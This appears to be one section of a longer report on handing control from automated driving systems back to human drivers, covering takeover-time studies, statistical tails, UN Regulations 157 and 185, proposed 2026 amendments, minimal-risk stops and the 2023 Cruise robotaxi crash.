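| 1.5 s | 45 m | Looks up | There is a lorry ahead |
| 3.5 s | 105 m | Drops the phone on the seat | The lorry is getting closer |
| 4.5 s | 135 m | Grips the wheel | Nothing new |
| 6 s | 180 m | Starts to steer left | The left lane looked empty in one glance |
| 9 s | 270 m | Checks the mirror again | A car is coming up fast in the left lane |

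### Why the hands are ready first

A driver looking at her phone can grip the wheel without knowing anything about the traffic, because the wheel is always in the same place, but she needs several looks to understand the traffic. One glance in the mirror shows her where a car is, but she needs a longer look or a second one to judge how fast it is approaching. She cannot start assessing the traffic until she looks up from the phone.

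*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on takeovers. It cites experiments in which drivers took about the same time to get physically ready in different situations, possibly because the movement is largely a reflex. A driver with both hands on the wheel may therefore still have little idea of what is around her.

This affects the statistics because researchers measure takeover time in two main ways. The international standard, ISO/TR 21959, ends the interval at "the start of manual driving". Some researchers take that to mean the first visible sign of physical readiness, such as hands on the wheel or a press of a button. Others take it to mean the first deliberate input, usually a steering angle above 2 degrees or a brake pedal pressed by more than 10%. The driver in the table has a takeover time of 4.5 seconds by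 the first definition and 6 seconds by the second. Liang and colleagues use the second definition and exclude studies that do not.

*Steering through Time* (2026) also counts pressing the accelerator as taking over. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* instead uses "takeover time" to mean the interval between the driver taking over and the collision. The 2-degree threshold is only a rough sign of a deliberate action, since a startled driver who jerks the wheel will cross it too.

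### Seconds in the simulator and on Californian roads

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) is the largest collection of measurements, a meta-analysis of 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, and the figures ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

Each of these figures, which Liang and colleagues describe as 520 takeover cases, is the mean (or an adjusted median) for a group of people in one experimental condition, not a single takeover. Times for individual drivers vary much more. In an experiment by Eriksson and Stanton with no urgent hazard, cited in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026), single takeovers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds.

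The extremes in the meta-analysis also come from different tasks. The longest time, 19.79 seconds, was measured from the start of a 60-second countdown. The shortest, an average of 0.87 seconds, came from an experiment in which participants only had to brake when they saw a red stop sign. Drivers of Level 2 systems, who should already have been watching the road, averaged 2.14 seconds, against 2.80 at Level 3 and above. Shi and Bengler (2022) point out that Weaver and DeLucia's meta-analysis covered only Level 3 for a similar reason.

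Takeovers on real roads look much faster. Favarò, Eurich and Rizvi analysed manufacturers' reports from tests in California between 2014 and 2017. Liang and colleagues report that the data cover 1,143 takeovers from four manufacturers, whose mean times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds, and calculate an overall average of 1.14 seconds.

These were professional test drivers, though. According to Dixit, Chand and Nair's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), which studied the first of these reports, they had passed formal training, stayed constantly alert and been told to take control whenever they felt it necessary. Google's drivers took an average of 0.83 seconds to react over 165 system failures, and Mercedes-Benz's took 0.84 seconds over 487. These averages are good evidence of how quickly a prepared person can act, but very little evidence of how quickly someone watching a film would.

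Even in this group, a few responses must have been much slower than the rest. The standard deviation at Mercedes-Benz was 0.90 seconds, larger than the mean, and no response can take less than zero seconds.

### What makes drivers slower or faster

Zhang and colleagues also compared conditions within the same experiment, which comes closer to isolating the effect of each factor.

| Comparison | Average change in takeover time | Studies |
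|---|---|---|
| Handheld device in use | +1.33 s | Six or more |
| Hands-free visual task, compared with no task | +0.29 s | Six or more |
| Long time budget, compared with a short one | +1.35 s | Six or more |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 s | Six or more |
| Eyes closed, compared with alert and no task | +1.19 s | Four or five |
| Other traffic present | +0.49 s | Four or five |
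| Request that the driver could anticipate | −0.54 s | Four or five |
| Sound or vibration, compared with a visual signal only | −1.41 s | Four or five |

Using a handheld phone delays takeover far more than watching a film on a mounted screen, apparently because the driver's arms have to move further. Zhang and colleagues conclude that drivers should not use handheld devices if they may have to take over urgently. Listening, talking and demanding mental tasks had no significant effect on takeover time in their statistical model, although a driver who is thinking hard about something else may still drive worse after taking over.

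Urgency has the largest effect in that model. Other things being equal, the model predicts a takeover time of 2.15 seconds in an urgent situation, 2.75 in a moderately urgent one and 3.43 when there is no hurry. Drivers with more time use it to check the mirrors or adjust their seat. Takeover time therefore partly measures how quickly people think they need to act, and the short times recorded in emergencies are poor evidence of how long a driver needs to understand the road.

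Findings conflict on how traffic affects the time drivers need to take back control. In an experiment by Körber and colleagues, which Liang and colleagues include in their review, young drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds to take over on a quiet road and 3.52 seconds in dense traffic. But *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time*, which covers 51 studies, associates higher traffic volumes with shorter times. Both findings could be right, because a driver has more to check on a busy road but may also feel that she has to act sooner.

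Studies have not found a consistent effect of age on how quickly drivers take back control. Li and colleagues found that older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds, compared with 3.61 for younger ones, while Körber and colleagues found no significant difference. Zhang and colleagues found no clear effect across six comparisons. Zhang and colleagues suggest that older people may make up for slower reactions by being more cautious or by getting less absorbed in other tasks. They also want tests with people over 80, so it is too early to conclude that age never matters.

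Many published average takeover times may be too low for everyday driving, because participants had practice. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people went through several conditions, and drivers are about a second faster the second time. An owner who has to take over twice a year will probably respond more like a participant on the first attempt.

Fatigue is harder to assess, because few of the papers that Zhang and colleagues collected recorded how drowsy their participants were. In an experiment by Feldhütter and colleagues, drivers had five seconds to take over. The tired ones braked harder, chose worse paths and were more likely to crash than the alert ones. Sleep is a bigger problem. *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* reports an experiment in which some participants slept in a seat that reclined to 45 degrees. When they had to take over, the car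 raised the backrest and gave them 30 seconds, three times as long as the driver on the motorway gets.

### Why averages mislead

Takeover times have a long right tail. Nobody can be much faster than the average, but some people are very much slower. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve, is a convenient way to represent this. The share of drivers who need longer than t seconds is then

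P(T > t) = 1 − Φ( ln(t/m) / σ )

Here m is the median, σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm, and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With an illustrative median of 2.5 seconds and σ of 0.6, about two-thirds of drivers fall between 1.4 and 4.6 seconds. For t = 6, the expression in the brackets is ln(2.4)/0.6 = 1.46, and the share is about 7%. For t = 10, the share is about 1%.

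The average of this distribution is 3 seconds. If a manufacturer allowed 6 seconds, one driver in 14 would still not have enough time to make a first input, let alone avoid a hazard. If a fleet issued 100,000 requests a day and gave drivers 10 seconds to respond, about 1,000 drivers would be late.

| Time budget | Late, with median 2.5 s and σ 0.6 | Late, if everyone holds a phone | Late, with median 2.5 s and σ 0.4 |
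|---|---|---|---|
| 4 s | 22% | 35% | 12% |
| 6 s | 7% | 14% | 1.4% |
| 10 s | 1% | 2.7% | 0.03% |

The phone column uses the model by Zhang and colleagues, in which a handheld device increases takeover time by 26%. The average rises only from 3 to 3.8 seconds, but the share of drivers who exceed a ten-second limit almost triples.

The last column has the same median but a narrower spread, which makes drivers roughly 40 times less likely to need more than ten seconds. Many single experiments have a spread closer to 0.4 than to 0.6. Real driving mixes phones, films, quiet roads and busy ones, which should widen the spread, but the averages alone don't show by how much. Small experiments can't settle the question either, because if 1% of drivers need more than ten seconds, a test with 40 people has a 67% chance of including none of them.

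The published figures also leave out the worst cases. Zhang and colleagues note that the reported means exclude participants who did not respond at all. A curve fitted to these figures therefore cannot predict how many drivers will be asleep. Zhang and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate crash risk or set a safe time budget, since accidents may come from extreme cases such as a driver who has fallen asleep.

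### Driving badly after taking over quickly

A driver can take back control in time but still unsafely. Zhang and colleagues point to several experiments in which having little time to respond or a high mental workload made drivers react quickly but dangerously, braking or steering hard.

Favaro, Eurich and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of Disengagements in Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, put 40 people in a simulated car that handed back control in a bend, with no advance warning. Participants had instructions to watch the road and stay in their lane. In 69% of cases the car left the lane unintentionally, yet all but one participant described their takeover as successful.

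On average, the car drifted up to 0.9 metres from the middle of the lane at 55 mph (about 88 km/h) and up to 2 metres at 65 mph. In a typical American lane, a car 1.8 metres wide crosses the line after drifting about 0.95 metres, so it would stay just inside the lane at the lower speed but go well over the line at the higher one. Drivers older than 55 drifted least.

Favaro and colleagues also found that 78% of participants first steered and accelerated instead of braking. Of these, 32% later remembered braking. Investigators who interview drivers after a crash should keep in mind that a driver may sincerely describe something she did not do.

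Traffic makes a takeover worse as well as slower. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reports a test of 57 people in a simulator at 100 km/h. Each had seven seconds to get around an obstacle in the lane. Nobody crashed, but in denser traffic the drivers braked harder, steered more sharply and came closer to a collision. A memory task before the request did not significantly change how hard people braked or steered, but it also reduced the smallest time to collision, an effect that takeover time alone would not show.

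Researchers have not agreed on how to measure the quality of a takeover. In their review, Liang and colleagues count 38 indicators, and some can conflict. For example, a driver who brakes violently scores well on time to collision with the obstacle ahead but may surprise the driver behind.

Collisions are the clearest measure of how well people take back control, and some people seem more prone to them than others. In *Highly automated driving*, working memory was the main predictor of a successful takeover, followed by hand-eye coordination and driving experience. But participants with better inhibitory control (the ability to hold back an impulse) had a higher risk of collision, possibly because they hesitated when they should have acted.

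Driving can remain unsteady long after the driver's first input. In a simulator study published in 2014, *Transition to manual*, Natasha Merat and colleagues found that drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their position in the lane. At 30 m/s, a car travels more than a kilometre in that time. The motorway driver who starts steering after six seconds would reach the rain four seconds later, well before her driving had settled.

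### Can a driver have too much time?

Liang and colleagues propose that the outcome of a takeover follows an inverted U as the time budget grows. With a very short budget, drivers panic or crash. With more time, results improve, peak and then slowly get worse. Their review sketches this curve without fitting it to data and calls it a starting point for research.

There is good evidence that giving drivers more time to take over helps, up to a point. Several experiments have compared time budgets of about four or five seconds with budgets of seven or eight, and the results generally favor the longer budget. But drivers use up part of any extra time. In an older review by Eriksson and Stanton, the average takeover time was 1.14 seconds in studies with a three-second budget and 3.04 seconds in those with a seven-second budget. The four extra seconds therefore gave drivers only about two more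 seconds to act after taking over.

There is also some evidence that the benefit of a longer time budget levels off. Wan and Wu tested budgets from 3 to 60 seconds and considered ten seconds acceptable, with little gain in safety beyond that. In the 2025 experiment by Liang and colleagues, results were about equally good when drivers had five or six seconds left after taking over, which seems consistent with this. But every driver had the same seven-second budget, so those with five or six seconds left were the ones who had responded within two seconds. They may have done well because they were quick or skilled, and would perhaps have done just as well with less time.

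The evidence for a decline at longer time budgets is much weaker. The review lists 11 experiments with their recommended budgets. In eight of them, the recommended budget is the longest one tested or longer, so those experiments cannot detect a decline. In the 2025 experiment, participants mostly wanted more than seven seconds. Yin and Pan found that older people preferred 45 seconds to 15.

A decline at long time budgets is still plausible, because a driver who looks up and sees nothing wrong may take an early request for a false alarm and go back to her phone. In one experiment with two-stage warnings, people paid more attention to their other task when the stages were nine seconds apart than when they were seven seconds apart. But part of the decline in the proposed curve comes from defining "outcome" to include comfort and efficiency as well as safety. Twenty seconds of boredom shouldn't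 be scored on the same scale as a collision. Until somebody tests long budgets and scores safety separately, the inverted U is a poor reason to give drivers less time, though it does suggest that the system should explain why it is making an early request.

### Testing people in simulators, on tracks and on roads

Most of this evidence comes from simulators. Only five of the 129 studies in the 2019 meta-analysis used a real car. Soares, Lobo and colleagues note in *Takeover performance evaluation using driving simulation* (2021) that a simulator can reproduce situations too risky to test in real traffic.

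In the 2025 experiment by Liang and colleagues, participants practised for ten minutes and then went through nine takeovers. Each time, the car drove itself for only 30 to 60 seconds before the takeover request. Unlike a driver who has been on the phone for half an hour, participants knew that a request would come soon. The researchers randomised the timing of the requests and the order of the scenarios, which made each request harder to predict, but participants still expected one.

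The *PADA-AD Test*, a standardised test of how well drivers take over, is meant to control for this. All participants should be equally detached from driving when the request to take over comes. The request should be as unpredictable as possible, but have a visible and realistic reason. The right response should depend on reading the whole scene, so that a participant who has merely learned to brake at the sound of a tone does not score well.

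Participants in takeover studies are often unlike the people who will buy the cars. For *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026), researchers recruited 41 people from a local university. They were 23 years old on average, had slept normally and had drunk no alcohol for a day. The data are therefore clean, but they cover only young, rested, sober drivers.

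People in a simulator also know they cannot get hurt, so they may feel less need to hurry. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* adds that they may underestimate their speed. Zhang and colleagues think the direction of an effect probably carries over to the road even if its size in seconds does not. If phones delay takeovers in a simulator, they very likely do so on a motorway too, but perhaps not by 1.33 seconds.

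Few studies directly compare takeover times on the road and in a simulator. Favaro and colleagues list one with a Tesla, in which drivers took 3.08 seconds to complete the takeover on the road and 4.56 seconds in the simulator. Liang and colleagues see a similar gap between the Californian road tests and the simulator studies. That comparison is less convincing because the gap could come entirely from differences between the drivers. The Californian drivers were trained and alert, while many of the simulator participants were busy with something else.

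Tests with real cars also have limits. Participants on a track notice that they are not in real traffic. On public roads, researchers have to wait for a takeover request or trigger a harmless one, and someone must be ready to intervene. The results therefore mostly describe calm takeovers, which tend to be slow because drivers don't need to hurry.

In most simulator experiments the researcher chooses how much time the driver gets to take over, but on a track or road that time depends on when the car detects its own limit. In the tests for *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, two cars drifted out of their lane at the limits of their systems. On average, one requested a takeover 0.56 seconds before leaving the lane, and the other 0.47 seconds before. Both warnings were shorter than the 0.83 seconds that even the trained test drivers in California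 took to respond, although they were watching the road and expecting trouble.

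## The handover procedure, step by step

A diagram in the draft UN guidance shows the states of an automated driving system, such as off, standby and active. UNECE lists a proposal to add an "available" state, in which the system isn't driving but may be checking whether the car is inside its operational design domain (ODD). A handover takes several steps, though the diagram shows it as a single arrow leading out of "active", and the system needs a condition for moving from each step to the next.

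| State | What ends it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The ADS drives | It foresees a limit | It detects the limit too late, or expects one that isn't there |
| Advance notice | The remaining time shrinks to the time budget | The driver forgets the notice |
| Takeover request | She starts to respond, or a few seconds pass without a response | She doesn't notice the signal |
| Escalated request | She starts to respond, or the time runs out | The signal startles her into a sudden movement |
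| Readiness check | Cameras and sensors indicate that she can drive | She looks at the road without taking it in |
| Transfer of control | She controls the car safely by herself | The car swerves when the ADS lets go |
| ADS off | She switches it on again | She thinks it is still driving |
| Fallback to an MRC, if she doesn't respond in time | The car has stopped, or she takes over after all | The car stops in a dangerous place |

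### How far ahead the car must detect a limit

At 130 km/h a car travels 361 metres in ten seconds. If the driver does not respond, the car needs another 163 metres to stop at 4 m/s², the hardest braking that UN Regulation No. 157 normally allows for such a stop.

| Speed | Distance in 10 s | Stopping distance at 4 m/s² | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 167 m | 35 m | 201 m |
| 80 km/h | 222 m | 62 m | 284 m |
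| 100 km/h | 278 m | 96 m | 374 m |
| 130 km/h | 361 m | 163 m | 524 m |

Cameras, radars and lidars on cars typically detect objects up to 200 or 300 metres away, which is too close for a full handover at motorway speed. For limits further ahead, the ADS needs other information. It can locate the end of the motorway using a map and its satellite position, and it can receive roadworks data from a traffic service. Both sources can be wrong, for example if a road crew moved the cones an hour ago. If the ADS predicts a limit ahead, it can also slow the car before the handover, which takes only 284 metres at 80 km/h.

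The ADS has to brake or steer around a sudden obstacle itself, because there isn't time to hand control to the driver. At 130 km/h, the car would reach a stationary lorry 250 metres ahead in less than seven seconds.

An ADS can reach some limits of its ODD without warning. A windscreen rain sensor, for example, detects rain only once drops land on it. The ADS then has to drive in the rain for the ten seconds of the takeover request and, if nobody responds, for the nine seconds it takes to stop from 130 km/h. A system for dry roads therefore needs to cope with at least 19 seconds of rain, and testers should check its driving during that time as carefully as its driving inside the ODD.

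### Fixed and adaptive time budgets

A fixed time budget gives every driver the same number of seconds to take over. To set an adaptive budget, the system predicts how long this driver will need in this situation and adds a buffer for the manoeuvre that follows. The prediction can take into account, for example, that the cabin camera shows the driver holding a phone.

In their 2025 simulator experiment, Liang and colleagues derived the buffer from drivers' wishes. After each takeover with the fixed budget of seven seconds, participants used a slider to show how much more or less time they would have liked, up to ten seconds either way. The researchers added the answer to the seven seconds and subtracted the takeover time. Drivers who had taken over within one or two seconds preferred a median buffer of 6.35 seconds, and slower drivers preferred 5.30 seconds. The proposed rule is

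time budget = predicted takeover time + b

where b is 6.35 seconds if the predicted takeover time is at most 3 seconds, and 5.30 seconds otherwise. A driver who should need 2 seconds gets 8.35, and one who should need 6 seconds gets 11.3.

The buffer consists of a safety buffer, during which the driver brakes or changes lane, and a comfort buffer, during which she no longer has to do anything urgent. Participants who spent less than a second on their manoeuvre tended to steer or brake in a rush, so Liang and colleagues recommend a safety buffer of at least one second. Neither denser traffic nor a harder memory task significantly changed how long the manoeuvre took, possibly because it was always the same single lane change.

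The rule's budgets were closer than the fixed seven seconds to what drivers said they wanted, with a mean absolute error 13% lower and a root mean square error 16% lower. The improvement is modest, and seven seconds was a weak baseline because most participants had wanted more. A fixed budget of eight or nine seconds might also have done better. Nobody drove with adaptive budgets, and the study measured the rule against preferences rather than crashes. Preferences also vary between experiments. Liang and colleagues cite one by Li and colleagues in which drivers could choose buffers of three to six seconds and most preferred four.

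The rule also has an odd jump. A driver with a predicted takeover time of 3.0 seconds gets 9.35 seconds, but one with 3.1 seconds gets only 8.4. The straight line the researchers fitted to the same preferences, 0.86 × takeover time + 6.14 seconds, avoids this jump and gives these drivers 8.7 and 8.8 seconds.

A prediction also describes a typical response, but some drivers will be much slower. If takeover times have a median of 3 seconds and the previous section's wide spread (σ of 0.6), about 3% of drivers need longer than 9.35 seconds even to begin. Adaptive budgets are therefore safest when they only add time to a fixed minimum. With a ten-second minimum, the rule would add time only for drivers whose predicted takeover time exceeds 4.7 seconds. Liang and colleagues limit their proposal to situations that are not time-critical, because the system has no extra time to give when another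 vehicle suddenly cuts in.

### Getting the driver's attention

A message on the dashboard works only if the driver is looking at it. She can miss a tone if she is deaf or wearing headphones, and she feels a vibration only where her body touches the seat, belt or wheel. Combining signals helps her notice one when she misses another. Zhang and colleagues found that adding sound or vibration to a visual signal also speeds up takeovers.

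*Take-over again* (Petermeijer, Bazilinskyy et al., 2017) compared sound, a vibrating seat and both together as signals to take over. Its 24 participants sat in a simulated car approaching a stationary vehicle. With both signals, they touched the wheel sooner than with vibration alone, but they did not brake or change lanes significantly sooner.

Some signals also came from only the left or right. Almost all participants passed on the left regardless, and most had not realised that the signals had a direction. A takeover request is evidently a poor way to tell an untrained driver where to go.

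Escalation means making the request stronger if the driver does not react. Starting with a loud alarm and a jolt of the brakes may make her jerk the wheel, and would be out of proportion for a motorway exit five minutes away. Advance notice suits foreseeable limits like this exit, because the driver can finish writing a message before the request comes. However, she may treat the real request as another reminder.

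### Judging whether the driver is ready

Most driver-monitoring systems use a small camera near the steering wheel or dashboard, with infrared light so that it also works at night. Software finds the eyes, nose and mouth, calculates which way the head points, and estimates gaze direction from the pupils and reflections on the eyes. It can also measure how much of each minute the eyelids are nearly closed, a common sign of drowsiness.

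Gaze estimates are coarse. An error of 3 degrees shifts the estimated point of gaze by 2.6 metres at a distance of 50 metres, about the width of a lorry. The system can detect whether the driver is looking at the road or at a phone, but not whether she has noticed a lorry ahead or the car beside it. Sunglasses that block infrared light can hide her eyes altogether.

A buckled belt and pressure on the seat show that somebody is in the driver's seat, and a cabin camera can show whether the seat is reclined or the driver's feet are on the dashboard. Two types of sensor are commonly used to detect hands on the wheel. A torque sensor measures twisting of the steering column, so it can miss a hand that rests lightly and register a weight hung on the rim as a hand. A capacitive sensor responds to the electrical properties of skin, but it doesn't show whether the hand is ready to steer.

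These sensors can only identify some drivers who are clearly not ready to take over, such as one who is asleep or facing the back seat. They don't measure whether the driver understands the traffic.

A stricter threshold for passing the check keeps more unready drivers from taking over, but it also rejects more ready ones. Suppose 5% of drivers are unready when checked, and the monitor detects 95% of them but wrongly rejects 2% of those who are ready. In 10,000 handovers, it lets 25 unready drivers take over and rejects 190 ready ones. If every rejection ended in a stop on the motorway, the car would stop needlessly almost eight times as often as it gave control to an unready driver. Repeating the check helps if a hand briefly covered the camera, but not if sunglasses hide the driver's eyes for the whole trip.

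### Letting go of the wheel

The ADS must also determine whether a movement of the controls is deliberate, because a driver can knock the wheel with a knee or lean on it while reaching for a bag. Nobody may be driving if the ADS switches off at the slightest touch, but if it resists too long, it prevents an alert driver from avoiding a hazard it has not detected.

One such accident involved a Waymo test van in Mountain View, California, in 2018. The Information reported that the test driver fell asleep and his foot touched the accelerator, which switched the van to manual driving. He did not wake up when the van warned him, and it hit the barrier in the middle of the motorway.

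An abrupt transfer can be dangerous even when the driver is awake. At 30 m/s in a bend with a radius of 900 metres, the car must accelerate sideways at 1 m/s² to follow the curve. If the ADS stops steering and the driver holds the wheel straight, the car drifts half a metre in the first second. After 1.4 seconds it has drifted 0.98 metres, enough for a typical car to cross the line in an American lane.

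In a gradual transfer, both steer for a while:

δ = (1 − w) · δ_ADS + w · δ_driver

Here δ is the resulting steering angle, δ_ADS and δ_driver are the angles commanded by the system and the driver, and w is the driver's share, which rises from 0 to 1. Basing w on the driver's actions is safer than basing it on elapsed time, because otherwise the ADS would stop steering after three seconds even if the driver had not begun to steer.

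A simulator experiment on shared control shows why the last step matters. In *Should Drivers Be Operating Within an Automation-Free Bandwidth?*, Petermeijer, Abbink and de Winter (2015) had 32 people drive with steering guidance that gently pulled the wheel towards the lane centre, sometimes continuously and sometimes only when the car was more than half a metre off. Continuous guidance kept the car closer to the centre. But when the researchers switched the guidance off without warning, drivers who had been getting continuous guidance briefly steered worse, while those who had been getting occasional guidance did not.

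Drivers also have to readjust to the feel of the car. Russell, Harbott and colleagues tested this on a track (*Motor learning affects car-to-driver handover in automated vehicles*, 2016). If the car's response to the wheel had changed while it drove itself, as it can when the speed changes, drivers steered differently at first and needed time to adapt. A gradual transfer of control gives them some of that time.

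Shared control works badly when the ADS and the driver steer in different directions. If the ADS steers left around a fallen ladder and the driver steers right, giving them equal control sends the car straight into it. A strong, deliberate movement by an attentive driver should therefore end shared control at once.

### The timing rules of Regulation No. 157

UN Regulation No. 157 sets fixed times for several of these steps. Since 2023 it has covered speeds up to 130 km/h, up from 60 km/h. *EU 2022/1426 & interpretation document and transition to large series* (2024), a slide deck from DG GROW, the European Commission's department for industry, describes the driver under this regulation as "present not engaged". The car therefore has to check throughout the trip that the driver is available.

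The system checks that the driver is available by looking for signs such as blinking, open eyes, deliberate head or body movements, or use of the controls. If it has not detected at least two of these signs in the last 30 seconds, it must warn her. If the warning continues for 15 seconds, it must issue a takeover request. It must also issue one if she leaves her seat for more than a second or unbuckles her belt.

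The request to take over consists of a visual signal and a sound or vibration. The car must escalate the request within four seconds. If the car is moving, the escalated request must include vibration or another signal the driver can feel. If the driver still does not respond, the car begins stopping by itself, but no earlier than ten seconds after the request began. If there is a severe fault, it may begin stopping immediately.

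Suppose a driver falls asleep at 130 km/h. If the car takes the longest time allowed before the request and then begins to stop as early as it may, the sequence looks like this:

| Time since the last signs that she was awake | What happens | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| 30 s | The car warns her | 1,083 m |
| 45 s | Takeover request | 1,625 m |
| 49 s | Escalated request with vibration | 1,769 m |
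| 55 s | The car begins to brake at 4 m/s² | 1,986 m |
| 64 s | The car stands still | 2,149 m |

A sleeping driver can thus travel more than two kilometres before the car stops. This is acceptable only because the ADS must keep driving safely until then.

For a planned event, such as the end of the motorway, the car must issue the takeover request early enough that it can still stop before that point if the driver doesn't respond. As soon as it issues the request, it must also stop any film playing on its built-in screen.

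No. 157 also limits accidental overrides. Steering overrides the system only above a threshold of force and duration, which depends on whether the driver is attentive. If the driver presses a pedal without holding the wheel, the system stays on and issues a takeover request. Under this rule, the Waymo van would have kept steering itself when the driver's foot pressed the pedal. After a request, the system may switch off when the driver takes hold of the wheel and the system has confirmed that she is attentive. She counts as attentive if she is looking mainly at the road ahead, looking at the mirrors, or moving her head in a way that fits the driving task.

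These rules are clear, and an authority can check them with a stopwatch, but they cover little of what makes a takeover good. A driver who grips the wheel and looks ahead may satisfy them before noticing the car coming up on her left.

### What Regulation No. 185 and the Chinese standard require

Regulation No. 185 calls the handover a "deactivation procedure" and distinguishes two types of feature. According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a blog post by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, an ADSF-1 needs a fallback user and an ADSF-2 does not. An ADSF-1 must verify that the fallback user is ready before it transfers control. If the user does not respond, the feature must bring the car to a minimal risk condition (MRC).

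The user must be "suitably engaged" before the system hands over control. Under the present wording, this involves touching the steering wheel, according to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the October proposals, and looking at the driving-task-relevant area, according to a May 2026 amendment listed by UNECE. Inside Global Tech reports that the draft also calls for safeguards against foreseeable misuse, such as disabling the manual controls while the ADS is active. This would prevent accidental steering, but in a car with a fallback user, the controls must work again as soon as the user needs them.

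China's GB 44721-2026 requires a Level 3 system to monitor the driver's ability to take over, as 蔺 reports. This ability is hard to measure, because a driver can blink, sit upright and wear her belt and still be too drunk or ill to drive. Sensors can detect some signs of inability, and a manufacturer should say which ones its system would miss.

### The changes proposed in October 2026

Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council, a Brussels organisation that campaigns for safer roads, want more precise rules for the handover. They submitted amendments to Regulation No. 185 and GTR No. 26 for the UN working group's October 2026 session in Sydney. GlobalAutoRegs summarises the amendments.

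| Proposed change | Gap it would close |
|---|---|
| An advance notice does not start the deactivation procedure | The text does not clearly define when the procedure begins |
| A visual signal plus sound or vibration continues until the procedure ends, and gets stronger if the user does not re-engage in the expected time | A user can miss a brief or weak signal |
| The car suspends entertainment that it offers only while the ADS drives | A film competes with the request for her attention |
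| "Suitably engaged" includes being in a position to operate the controls, looking at several relevant areas and having responded appropriately | A hand on the wheel and one look ahead do not show that she can drive |
| The ADS keeps the car safe throughout and gives up control gradually as the user takes over | The text contains no method for transferring control |
| If she is not suitably engaged when the time runs out, the ADS ends the procedure and goes to an MRC | Control could pass to an unready user |
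| An ADSF-1 goes directly to an MRC if there is too little time for a handover | The system could ask for a response that she has no time to give |
| An ADSF-2 starts a handover only if it judges the user available | The text could seem to require a handover whenever someone asks for it |

As of early November 2026, the working group had adopted none of these proposed changes. The group that will deal with amendments first meets in December. It decides by consensus, so a single determined opponent could delay or weaken the changes.

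Several of the proposals would extend to the new rules what UN Regulation No. 157 already requires of motorway systems, including escalating warnings, shutting off in-car entertainment and stopping the car if the driver doesn't respond. These should be the easiest to accept, since manufacturers have already built cars that comply. The proposal on entertainment covers only activities that the car provides or enables, so it would not shut off a handheld phone, the distraction that delays takeover most.

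The new test of engagement is the most valuable change and the hardest to apply. A system that accepts only one area of gaze might classify a mirror check as inattention, even though the driver is preparing properly. Allowing several areas corrects this. Requiring an "appropriate response" would also screen out some drivers who stare ahead without thinking. But on a straight, empty road, the appropriate response may be to hold the wheel still, which looks the same as doing nothing. Manufacturers could ask for a small action, such as pressing a button on the wheel, but a driver can learn to do that without looking up.

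According to GlobalAutoRegs, during a gradual transfer the ADS may take back some control if releasing it makes the car respond unsafely. This would help a driver who turns the wheel too far in a bend. But if the driver swerves to avoid a child the sensors have missed, the ADS could steer the car back towards the child. This risk is greatest when the ADS has requested the handover because its sensors are failing.

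### When the car stops by itself

If the driver never responds, the ADS has to choose where to stop. Stopping in its own lane is the easiest option for a system that is damaged or can't interpret its surroundings. A hard shoulder is usually safer, but to reach it the car may have to cross lanes of traffic, and it may have lost the sensors it needs to check them.

A car that stops in a live motorway lane mainly endangers the people who arrive later. Suppose a driver at 120 km/h comes round a bend and sees the stationary car 120 metres ahead. If she reacts in 1.5 seconds, she covers 50 metres before her brakes act. Braking at 6 m/s² over the remaining 70 metres, she hits the car at 59 km/h. If the lane carries 1,000 vehicles an hour, about 167 drivers have to avoid the stopped car in ten minutes. The people inside it may be asleep or unwell.

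An eight-car crash on the San Francisco–Oakland Bay Bridge in November 2022 shows the danger, although it involved driver assistance. A Tesla slowed sharply and stopped in the far-left lane, and the vehicles behind ran into it and each other. Nine people were injured. NHTSA data showed that the car's driver assistance had been active within 30 seconds of the crash.

The UN rules so far leave largely open where a vehicle should stop. Besides its list of resting positions, Canada proposed requiring the ADS to select an MRC as well as attempt to reach it. In July 2026 the drafters of the UN guidance removed provisions on the chosen stop location from a text about failures to reach an MRC. They postponed deciding what to do about crashes to which that location contributed. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the United Kingdom has also asked how systems should assess the risk of an MRC and what they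 should do after reaching it.

Features with and without a fallback user may need to be treated differently. UNECE lists an April 2026 proposal to omit an explanation of this point from the guidance, because the experts had not fully explored the differences. If there is a fallback user, the car can keep requesting a takeover while it slows down, and the user can still take control, whereas an empty taxi has nobody inside to correct a bad choice.

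### The Cruise crash of 2023

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but hit her, and she ended up underneath it. It stopped briefly, then tried to pull over, dragging her about six metres at up to 12 km/h. She survived with serious injuries.

According to Cruise's recall report to NHTSA, the software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, after which it was programmed to pull over out of traffic. The engineering firm Exponent, which Cruise hired to investigate, found that the woman's feet and legs had remained visible to one of the car's cameras, but the system did not track her as a person lying there. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed the software so that they would remain stationary after similar collisions.

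Pulling over added to the woman's injuries because the system had not determined what it had hit or where she was. That is a sensible response to a scraped door on a busy road, but a careful human driver who had just run into a pedestrian would have left the car where it was and got out to look.

Staying put can't be a universal rule either, since on a motorway it leaves everyone in the path of traffic. At city speeds, however, waiting after a collision usually just delays others, while moving can kill a person under the car. A robotaxi that may have hit someone should therefore move only when it has positive evidence that nobody is under or beside it. Most cars have few sensors that cover the area underneath, so that evidence may have to come from a remote assistant or a person at the scene. Testers can check the rule on a closed site by placing a soft dummy partly under the car after a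 staged collision and recording whether the wheels turn.

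## Whether the human driver should be the fallback

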